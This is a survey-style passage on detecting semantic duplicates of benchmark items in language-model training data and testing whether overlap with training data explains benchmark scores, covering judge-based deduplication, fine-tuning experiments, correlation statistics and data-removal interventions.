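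Lewis and colleagues then compared scores on questions with and without such overlap. On one collection, the language model BART correctly answered 68% of the questions that had a training paraphrase, but under 1% of those whose answer never appeared in training. BART scored 26.5% overall, while copying the answer of the nearest training question scored 26.7%. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because questions with new answers also tend to be about rarer things.

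Yang and colleagues replaced the annotators with GPT-4. To show that word matching is not enough, they first had a language model reword test items until a word-matching filter missed them. After training on reworded GSM8K test problems, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 95.3% on the originals, up from 28.7%. They then compared detection methods on MMLU questions, each paired with a reworded version, a translation or a random question. Matching runs of ten words found none of the reworded or translated questions, and one embedding model missed nearly all the Chinese translations. GPT-4 detected almost all of both. But a random question is much easier to reject than a near neighbour, so this test is a weak measure of false alarms.

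They also searched real training sets. CodeAlpaca, generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Developers who train on synthetic data can therefore include duplicates of benchmark problems without copying the benchmark.

The procedure now usually has five steps.

1. Define what counts as a duplicate, including what to do with changed numbers and more general problems.
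2. For each benchmark item, retrieve the training items with the highest embedding similarity, and add those with high word overlap.
3. Have a judge compare each pair using the definition.
4. Have people label a sample of the pairs without seeing the scores or the judge's verdicts, and compute the judge's error rates.
5. Report the duplicates found, the number of candidates per item and the error rates.

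*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a recent version of this check. The developers cut texts into overlapping windows and scored each pair of texts by their most similar windows, which helps to find a benchmark question inside a long prompt. For each benchmark question, they kept the top 20 candidates on a combined score and the top two on each separate measure. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the pairs that passed a minimum similarity. About a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a maths benchmark, had a match. Some matches were Chinese translations that asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer.

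To measure recall, the developers altered benchmark questions in 13 ways and counted how many altered versions each method detected. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, word overlap detected 26%, embedding similarity 61% and the judge 88%, all without false alarms. The questions the methods should have rejected came from a different benchmark, so the test leaves out the hardest case, a problem from the same template with different numbers. The developers also point out that a judge can't correct a failed search, because it only receives the pairs that the search finds.

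For programming problems, running code can replace the judge. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) took each training problem with a similarity above 0.8 to a test problem and ran up to five of the test problem's solutions on the training problem's unit tests. If any solution passed, the training problem counted as contaminated. This flagged 288 of 7,238 problems. Running code avoids disputes about wording, but would miss a duplicate that expects its input in another format.

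Some developers stop before the judging step. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a filter that matches runs of eight tokens, and warns that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. *X-Coder* (2026) reports little word overlap and a maximum embedding similarity below 0.88 between its synthetic prompts and a programming benchmark, and concludes that there are no near-duplicates. That conclusion is premature for paraphrases, because Yang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 to detect reworded items with an embedding model from the same family. Someone should read the pairs just below 0.88.

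A judge's false alarms also add up over many candidates. Suppose it flags 1.4% of different problems as duplicates and its errors are independent. By the same formula as for finding duplicates in a sample, a benchmark item with 100 candidates and no duplicates has a 76% chance of being flagged at least once, so most of a clean benchmark could look contaminated.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

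Spiesberger and colleagues applied the procedure to their 260 GB sample of Olmo 3's training data. They embedded the sample with llama-embed-nemotron-8B, which ranked second on a widely used leaderboard at the time, and searched it for duplicates of MBPP problems and of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For each problem and each of five training datasets, they judged either the closest 100 or a random 100 of the top 0.1% of matches.

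Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it flagged. The researchers tested Flash on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. Where the benchmark problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs of different problems.

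Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Many duplicates were nothing like paraphrases. The researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, and the table gives the most common types.

| Relationship to the benchmark problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
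|---|---|---|
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |

The researchers consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and they did not search most of the pretraining data. However, false alarms raise the share of problems with at least one duplicate. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates sampled from the top 0.1% were duplicates. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each among hundreds of candidates, so an error rate around 1% could inflate the 75.9% considerably. The 23 hand-labelled pairs per category are too few to rule out such a rate. The second judge probably removed many false alarms, but the published error rates cover only the first judge.

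Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the methods published for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with several other baselines. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. These percentages somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and had probably removed the duplicates that such methods catch most easily.

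### Training on the duplicates

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a score. To test whether they can, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen items). These were either exact copies or synthetic semantic duplicates, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. The team then tested the model on the original items of both halves and on a related control benchmark.

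The three benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR. MuSR is a set of long murder mysteries generated from logic trees. The researchers made semantic duplicates of a mystery by writing a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that do not affect the solution. For comparison, they also trained on the non-duplicate corpus items nearest to the benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it includes only one of several kinds of semantic duplicate.

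| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (several branches changed) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
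| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR is the clearest example of shallow generalisation. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves and hardly changed on the control, TrueDetective, which also consists of mysteries. But Olmo 3 scores only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the control may be too hard for the model to show any improvement.

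On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped both halves, while semantic duplicates barely helped or did harm. Olmo 3's earlier training had included about half of the benchmark, so the model had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

MBPP had the best-matched control, HumanEval, since both consist of short Python tasks. HumanEval was also the only control that improved, from 55.3% to 67.0% with semantic duplicates, which counts against a general claim that such gains stay within one benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance, and only the MBPP experiment came close to doing so.

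Exact copies do not always help much with unseen items. On MBPP, they raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* similarly attributes gains from copies of a maths benchmark to memorisation. The models in that study had at most 344 million parameters and were given the copies in pretraining, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning larger models.

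### The nearest items that are not duplicates

For a coverage analysis, the table's most important rows are those for the nearest non-duplicates, because they show whether closeness in embedding space is enough to raise a score. These items changed accuracy by 2.6 points on MuSR and 2.4 on MBPP, both within the margin of error, and lowered it by 14 points on ZebraLogic. Topical closeness alone therefore did not explain the gains from duplicates.

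The three benchmarks support this conclusion to different degrees. The nearest corpus items to MuSR had a similarity of only about 0.4, which most coverage scores would not count as close, and none was a comparable mystery. ZebraLogic is a better test, because most of its near neighbours were easier puzzles of the same kind. On MBPP, semantic duplicates beat the nearest non-duplicates by 4.8 points on the unseen half, but each of the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

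The comparison also doesn't show whether the training items had to be duplicates to improve scores. On MuSR, the unseen half improved as much as the seen half, so training on a duplicate of a particular mystery gave no visible advantage on it. The improvement may have come from practice on MuSR-style mysteries with good worked answers. Training on new mysteries from the same generator, with no counterpart in the test set, would test this explanation.

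Which model wrote the answers also mattered. In a shorter MuSR run, accuracy reached 87.1% with exact copies of the problems answered by Claude Opus 4.5, and 82.5% with the same problems answered by GPT-4.1 mini.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In the experiments above, the training data consisted entirely of duplicates, which is far from a normal training run. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore tried a smaller dose. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates, which works out at 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items for each exercise. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary training items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries was:

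| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

All three gains are statistically significant, but the one for Olmo 3 is the least convincing. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of its gap after ten arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models showed gains after both five and ten passes.

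It is less certain that the dose of duplicates was realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose basic exercises are common in any collection of code, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated all 125 seen mysteries at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training data. The rate may also be too high. At that rate, the roughly 350 million texts in the search would contain about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP exercise, but an appendix to the paper mentions tens to a hundred. If the appendix figure includes more than the pairs the judge saw, the true rate is over a thousand times lower.

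The study covers models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the size of the effect could differ in larger models. The search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so MuSR and the apparently clean CodeForces problems may also have duplicates in the other 99%.

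## Testing whether overlap predicts scores

If overlap with the training data explains a model's scores, the model should do better on benchmarks or items with more overlap than on equally difficult ones with less. Difficulty has to be matched because easy questions are often common too. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard items, and a model gets 80% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, whether or not the training data covers them. If the training data covers 400 of the easy items and 100 of the hard ones, accuracy is (320 + 30) / 500 = 70% on the covered items and (80 + 120) / 500 = 40% on the rest. This 30-point gap comes entirely from difficulty, since the model is equally accurate on covered and uncovered items of the same difficulty.

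### Comparing benchmarks

The simplest test is to rank the benchmarks by overlap and by score, and check whether the two orders match. The scores need rescaling first, because guessing gets 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions. It is common to set chance to 0 and a perfect score to 100, so 40% on four-option questions and 60% on yes-or-no questions both become 20.

The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If dᵢ is the difference between benchmark i's rank by overlap and its rank by score, and there are no ties, then

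ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For seven benchmarks, n(n² − 1) is 336, so ρ = 1 − Σdᵢ²/56. If overlap were unrelated to scores, all 5,040 possible orders would be equally likely. Σdᵢ² is at most 12 in 121 of them, which gives a ρ of at least 0.786. Another 121 have a ρ of −0.786 or lower, so the two groups make up 4.8% of the orders. Including the next possible values, ±0.75, would raise the share to 6.6%, so 0.786 is the critical value at the usual 5% level.

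With seven benchmarks, one misplaced benchmark can be enough to make the correlation non-significant. Suppose overlap and score rank the benchmarks in the same order, except that the benchmark with the most overlap comes fourth by score. It is off by three places and three others are off by one, so Σdᵢ² = 9 + 3 = 12 and the result is just significant. If it comes fifth, Σdᵢ² is 20, ρ falls to 0.64, and the result is no longer significant. By a standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance in only about 16% of studies with seven benchmarks. Raising that to 80% takes about 30 benchmarks.

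A non-significant result from seven benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence against a relationship. If the analyst tried several overlap measures, a significant result is also suspect, because with six independent measures the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four.

Seven benchmarks are also too few to group by difficulty. The analyst can instead correlate overlap with the score gain from the training under study, which removes much of the difference in difficulty. Alternatively, the analyst can use a single benchmark and compare models trained on different data.

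### Comparing items

Comparing items within a benchmark is usually more informative than comparing whole benchmarks, because a single benchmark often has hundreds of items with the same format and scoring rule. This requires an overlap value for each item. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses the average cosine distance from a test question to its 100 nearest training questions, which is less affected by one unusual neighbour than the distance to the nearest question is.

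The next requirement is a difficulty estimate. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) takes the share of 66 language models that solve each prompt. To test whether models succeed and fail on the same prompts when those prompts are close in embedding space, the paper compares pairs of neighbours with control pairs from the same category. The control prompt's difficulty differs from the neighbour's by only 0.004 on average. A coverage analysis can copy this design by pairing each covered item with an uncovered one of the same category and difficulty, then averaging the differences in score. With enough items, a logistic regression does a similar job:

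log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · overlap + γ · difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and β is positive if overlap helps at a given difficulty.

Such controls can change a result substantially. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) split benchmark items by a statistic other than overlap and found a 7.3-point accuracy gap between the halves. Holding the items' average loss fixed reduced the gap to 3.7 points. Plotting the share of items with a duplicate against difficulty is a quick way to see whether difficulty might matter. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with CodeForces ratings and ZebraLogic grid sizes.

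Difficulty estimates from other language models can hide a real effect of overlap on scores. If those models also trained on leaked benchmark items, the items will look easy, and controlling for difficulty will remove that effect. Human success rates avoid this problem, as do the evaluated model's own scores from before the training under study.

With 500 covered and 500 uncovered items and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about 3.2 points, so a true difference of 9 points would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Detecting smaller differences as reliably requires more items or several benchmarks.

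### Yauney, Reif and Mimno's test

Yauney and colleagues tested the similarity hypothesis at both levels. They used two pretraining datasets, the Pile (800 GB of mostly English text) and C4 (about 365 million web documents), and three models. Pythia-6.9B was trained on the Pile, and T5 v1.1 XL was trained on C4. Flan-T5 XL is a version of T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks.

The benchmark tasks came from BIG-bench Lite, a deliberately varied collection. For each task, the researchers computed six measures of similarity to the pretraining data:

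- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies of word pairs (bigrams)
- the MAUVE score
- the cosine similarity of each example to the nearest pretraining document, averaged over the task
- the same with the nearest 1,000 documents
- the model's perplexity on the input, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability
- the model's perplexity on the correct answer, given the input

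The table shows the correlations with scores when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, nearest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cosine, nearest 1,000 | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Input perplexity | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
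| Answer perplexity | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

They also tested both T5 models with two worked examples in the prompt, which made 30 correlations in all. To account for the number of tests, they required a p-value below 0.0017, and no correlation had a p-value that low.

This test had little power. The p-values correspond to 16 tasks, and with that many, a correlation must reach about 0.72 to be significant. A true correlation of 0.5 would have done so only about one time in ten. The results for cosine similarity are still discouraging for coverage analyses, because its correlations ranged only from −0.26 to 0.19 across all five settings. Bigram divergence correlated more strongly with Flan-T5's scores, at −0.67 and −0.64, and the researchers consider it more promising if the relationship holds in a more targeted test. Flan-T5 was also the best-performing model, but C4 is only part of its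 training data, so similarity to C4 does not measure overlap with everything it trained on.

Most of the measures did not agree with each other either. The two cosine measures had a correlation of 0.95, but no other pair was significantly correlated after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. MAUVE and nearest-document similarity use the same embeddings, yet their correlation was −0.48 on C4 and −0.38 on the Pile. A task can therefore be relatively close to the pretraining data by one measure and relatively far from it by another.

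The researchers compared individual examples, up to 100 from each task, with every document in the pretraining data, which took about 90 seconds per example for the Pile. Examples that the model answered correctly were not consistently closer to a pretraining document than those it got wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Whether it answered an example correctly was unrelated to how similar the example was to the pretraining or fine-tuning data. These comparisons remove differences between tasks, but examples within a task can still vary in difficulty.

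Similarity did predict performance across translations of the same task. The researchers translated two tasks into many languages: an easy one, naming the web forum that a post came from, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. English was closest to the Pile and had the highest accuracy. When they translated only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each English example, accuracy tended to decline gradually as the translated share grew. The result mostly shows a difference between English and the other languages, because the measure could not reliably rank languages far from the Pile. It may also partly reflect translation errors.

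Accuracy at predicting whether the same posts were from before or after noon was at chance in every language. The wording of a post about bicycles indicates which forum it came from, but not what time of day it was posted.

Yauney and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hypothesis. All the benchmark tasks may be so similar to the pretraining data that the remaining differences hardly matter. Similarity might matter more in models above 7 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, and other measures might capture it better. They also point out that the influence of similarity cannot be detected in a model that fails every task or solves them all.

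### Newer models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the similarity of each training dataset to each benchmark with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. The correlation between this similarity and the average gain in score was 0.112, which was not significant. Low statistical power is a less likely explanation here, because ten datasets and 12 benchmarks give up to 120 pairs, although pairs that share a dataset or benchmark are not independent. BERTScore may be a poor choice, because its designers meant it to compare individual sentences.

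Topic still mattered at a coarse level, since maths data helped most on maths benchmarks. Perplexity predicted gains better than similarity did, and training data to which the base model already assigned a high probability tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity depends on the training data and the model, not the benchmark, so a coverage analysis of queries would miss it.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found a much clearer relationship by keeping each benchmark fixed and varying the training corpus. They trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy, is

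H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. Suppose a benchmark uses two words equally often. If each makes up 1/1,024 of a corpus, the cross-entropy is 10 bits. If one makes up 1/256 and the other 1/65,536, it is (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 bits. A corpus scores badly when words that matter in the benchmark are rare in it.

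Lower cross-entropy went with higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks. With only a few corpora, this could easily happen by chance on one benchmark, but the best corpus differed between benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, led on science questions, while the older C4 led on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. General quality cannot explain why the order changes. Leakage is also unlikely to explain the results on most of the benchmarks. The researchers checked 12, and in nine of them, under 0.3% of items shared a run of 13 words with the corpora. They do not rule out leakage for MMLU and SciQ, a set of science questions.

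The benchmarks in this study suit a word-frequency measure because the model answers by picking the candidate text it assigns the highest probability. The measure failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The corpora also differ in genre and filtering, so a stronger test is to select training documents that match a target benchmark, as another part of this study and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) do.

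The correlations in these two studies come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also tried their document selection on a 30-billion-parameter model, but they compared only one selected training mix with one ordinary mix. We therefore don't know whether similarity matters more in much larger models.

### Cases where overlap predicts results

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest correlations in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*. They studied a small neural network that other researchers had prepared to learn formal languages from few examples. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained the network on 10 or 100 strings from each of 56 languages, tested it on a million strings, and measured overlap as the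 share of test strings that also appeared in the training set. The correlation between overlap and test loss was −0.75 with 10 training strings and −0.65 with 100. Lower loss is better, so the network tended to do better where overlap was high.

Overlap explained why some complex languages looked easier than simple ones. In A2en, a complex language, nearly 96% of the test strings were "a" or "aa", and both were in the training set. The test set of aABb, a simpler language, had 13,717 different strings, and only six of them were among the 10 training strings.

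Differences in difficulty between languages probably account for some of this correlation. A language with few likely strings produces a high overlap, and its strings are also easier to predict for a learner that has found the rule. Subtracting each language's lowest achievable loss would remove that part of the correlation.

In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship using a tool that predicts, from a question's text, whether each of 112 language models will answer correctly. They left each of ten benchmarks out of the tool's training in turn and measured how much its accuracy on that benchmark fell. They then compared the drops with the cosine similarity between the average direction of the omitted benchmark's question embeddings and that of the other nine.

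With one of the two text encoders tested, this similarity was 0.97 for the reasoning benchmarks LogiQA and MathQA, where accuracy fell only slightly. It was 0.71 for PIQA and 0.36 for GSM8K, where accuracy fell more. MMLU was an exception, because its accuracy fell a lot despite a similarity of 0.93. Its 57 subjects differ in ways that a single average direction hides. Averaging over a coverage plot can hide the same kind of variety.

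Yao and colleagues describe a trend but don't give a correlation coefficient. With ten benchmarks, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The result also concerns only the tool. A low similarity for PIQA means that the tool learned little from the other benchmarks about which models succeed on PIQA, though the models themselves may still do well on it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured overlap in a model's activations. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fitted PCA to the activations of the training prompts before fine-tuning and kept up to 128 components. For an evaluation prompt with activation a, the overlap was

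‖P(a − μ)‖ / ‖a − μ‖

where μ is the training mean and P projects onto those components. A value of 1 means that the prompt differs from the training mean only in directions along which the training prompts vary a lot.

They then compared how fine-tuning changed the activations of training and evaluation prompts. The activations of evaluation prompts with more overlap changed more like those of the training prompts. With 128 components and the activation at the last token of the prompt, a curve fitted to overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity at layer 32, averaged over three setups. When random directions replaced the components, this fell to 3%, so projecting onto 128 dimensions does not alone explain the result.

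The relationship was much weaker elsewhere, explaining 26% of the variation at layer 64, the model's last, and 25% at layer 32 when the researchers averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens. All three setups used models from the Qwen2.5 family and a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The outcome was a change in activations rather than a behaviour score, so the study does not establish that overlap predicts how badly the model behaves. In a separate analysis, activations of the evaluation prompts alone, without any comparison with training prompts, explained 20–50% of the variation in behaviour scores. An overlap measure should therefore be judged by whether it predicts scores better than the evaluation prompts alone.

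### Why overlap predicts some results and not others

The main difference is whether the overlap measure captures something the answer depends on. In the study of formal languages, the strings that overlap are the ones the network has to predict. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counted how often 2,000 people, places and other entities occurred in a model's pretraining data. The model's judgments of their popularity matched these counts more closely than they matched Wikipedia page views. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, changed the wording of test items and found that models rely on words the items share with the pretraining data, though less so for tasks that require formal linguistic knowledge. For the before-or-after-noon task, however, similar posts contain almost no information about the answer.

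The result also depends on what varies besides similarity. Translating one task, or testing several corpora on one benchmark, keeps the required skill the same. The tasks in BIG-bench Lite require different skills, and those differences can easily outweigh any effect of similarity.

Scores also need to vary enough to reveal a relationship. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained models on text translated into English and tested them on English grammar. With 100 MB of text, accuracy barely varied and had almost no correlation with the original language's similarity to English. With 1 GB, the correlation was 0.61 across 19 models. A coverage analysis could likewise miss a real relationship if models score near the maximum on all its benchmarks.

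The choice of outcome may explain some of the rest. Loss and activations can register small changes, while accuracy changes only when the model switches to a different answer.

Most coverage analyses resemble the negative cases because they use a general-purpose embedding model to compare benchmarks that require different skills. A high coverage score in these analyses is weak evidence that accuracy will be high.

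### Reporting scores by overlap

An overall score can hide a failure on items unlike the training data. In one experiment, Well and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 strings of the form "n a's, then n b's". It scored perfectly on the 25 most frequent strings, many of which it had probably seen in training. When they tested it on strings up to n = 1,000, it never correctly predicted where a string should end if n was above 38.

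The analyst can reveal such failures by reporting scores separately for groups of items with different amounts of overlap. Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, did this for a 3-billion-parameter model that writes quantum programs. In the 400-item test split from which they drew their benchmark, 8.5% of the items were verbatim copies of training items and 74.5% were variants of training items. They tested whether a short plan listing the program's main structural decisions helps the model, and compared the model with a control model trained for the same number of steps without plans. The table shows how often the program's structure fully matched the reference on one family of problems.

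| Test items | Number | Without plan | With plan | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 55.0% | 78.0% | 23.0 (13.0 to 33.0) |
| Seen in some training split | 80 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 22.5 (12.5 to 32.5) |
| Unseen in the splits used for training | 46 | 50.0% | 73.9% | 23.9 (8.7 to 39.1) |
| Unseen in any split | 20 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 25.0 (0.0 to 50.0) |

An item counts as seen here if the same underlying problem appears in training, even with a different circuit depth. The groups overlap because the researchers did not train on every split of the corpus.

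Both models did worse on unseen problems. Without a plan, accuracy was 25 points lower on the 20 items unseen in any split than on the other 80. Memorisation could explain this, but the unseen problems may also be harder, and with 20 items the difference is only borderline significant. The gain from the plan was about the same in every group, so simple recall of training items is unlikely to explain it. Overlap may therefore have inflated both models' scores but not the difference between them.

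The result for the 20 unseen items is not significant on its own (p = 0.18), but this does not mean that the plan stopped working there. To test whether overlap affects the gain, the right comparison is between the gain on these items and the gain on all items. Guo and Huang estimate that the gain on the unseen items was 2.0 points larger, but the interval, from −22.8 to 26.0, is too wide to show whether overlap has an effect.

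An analyst should group the benchmark items before looking at the scores, for example into verbatim copies, semantic duplicates, close items that are not duplicates, and the rest, and then report each group's size, average difficulty, and scores before and after training. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±22 points for 20 items, ±10 for 100, and ±5 for 400. If a benchmark has few unseen items, the analyst may therefore need to add new ones to measure how the model performs without overlap.

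## Testing the explanation by changing the training data

Overlap can correlate with scores even when it doesn't affect them. For example, developers who collect data close to a benchmark may also write better training answers. Testing whether the overlap itself raised the score requires training the model again on different data. A data intervention is an experiment that changes the training data or its reward, keeps everything else the same, and measures the change in scores.

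### What an intervention compares

Suppose a model trained on overlapping data A together with other data B. The effect of A on a benchmark is

effect = S(B + A) − S(B + C)

where S is the score after training and C is an equal amount of unrelated data in place of A. Without C, the second model would also get less training. A developer who trained on B + A knows only the first score, and a coverage analysis of A can't supply the second. *LeakScale* (2026) makes the same point about contamination. Evidence that a model saw a test item establishes a risk, but usually lacks the comparison needed to measure the effect on the score.

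*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) is a good model for the comparison. The researchers added 200 items from a question-answering benchmark to a model's training data and held out another 200. They did this with five random seeds, and paired each run with a clean run that had the same starting model, background data, data order and number of steps. If E is the accuracy on the added items and H the accuracy on the held-out items, a simple version of their measure is

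D = (E − H in the contaminated run) − (E − H in the clean run)

Suppose the contaminated model gets 62% of the added items and 50% of the held-out ones right, and the clean model gets 55% and 51%. Then D = 12 − 4 = 8 points. Subtracting the clean model's 4-point gap corrects for the added items happening to be easier.

D misses any gain that spreads to the held-out items. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, so D would have been near zero. The analyst should therefore also report how much H changed between the two runs.

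Several seeds are necessary because two training runs on the same data can give different scores, and a single pair of runs gives no estimate of this variation. If the score difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, five pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points for the mean difference. The starting model's training data may already have included the benchmark, so even a well-run comparison measures only the effect of the added exposure.

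There are four main designs:

- Remove the overlapping data. If the score holds up, the model did not need that data to reach it.
- Train on distant data only. If the score rises, closeness was not necessary for the gain.
- Keep the queries and change the reward or the answers. Query coverage is then the same in both runs and cannot explain a difference between them.
- Build training and test sets with known gaps. The researcher chooses what is missing from training and can compare different kinds of distance.

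### Removing the overlapping data

CLIP is an image model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then sort new images into named categories. It recognises sketches far better than older classifiers trained on photographs. One explanation is that its training data, hundreds of millions of images from the web, includes sketches much like those in the tests.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) began by checking whether similarity predicted accuracy, and found that it did. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data.

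For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the older classifiers, and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million web images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimate that an ImageNet classifier equally good at photographs would get about 14% of the sketches right. The deleted images therefore account for only about 15% of CLIP's 36-point advantage, and the researchers concluded that high similarity was not the main reason for it.

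A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the first study, reached a different conclusion. It found that a similarly pruned dataset from the first study still contained around 11 million renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other non-photographic images. The first study had deleted a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test sketch, but had kept most sketches of other things.

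For the new study, they labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. They used the classifier to collect 57 million natural images, then trained CLIP on those and on two other datasets of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on test sets after they removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
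|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, but putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy (second row).

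This result is compatible with the measurements in the 2023 study, although the researchers write that it "directly challenges" that study. One experiment removed the nearest neighbours of individual test images, which contributed little, and the other removed a whole style, which contributed a lot.

The same problem would arise with language models. Deleting the nearest neighbours of every benchmark item can leave thousands of training items with the same format or the same kind of puzzle. If the score then doesn't drop, the analyst can conclude that it didn't depend on those neighbours, but not that the model generalised to a new kind of task.

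### Training on distant data only

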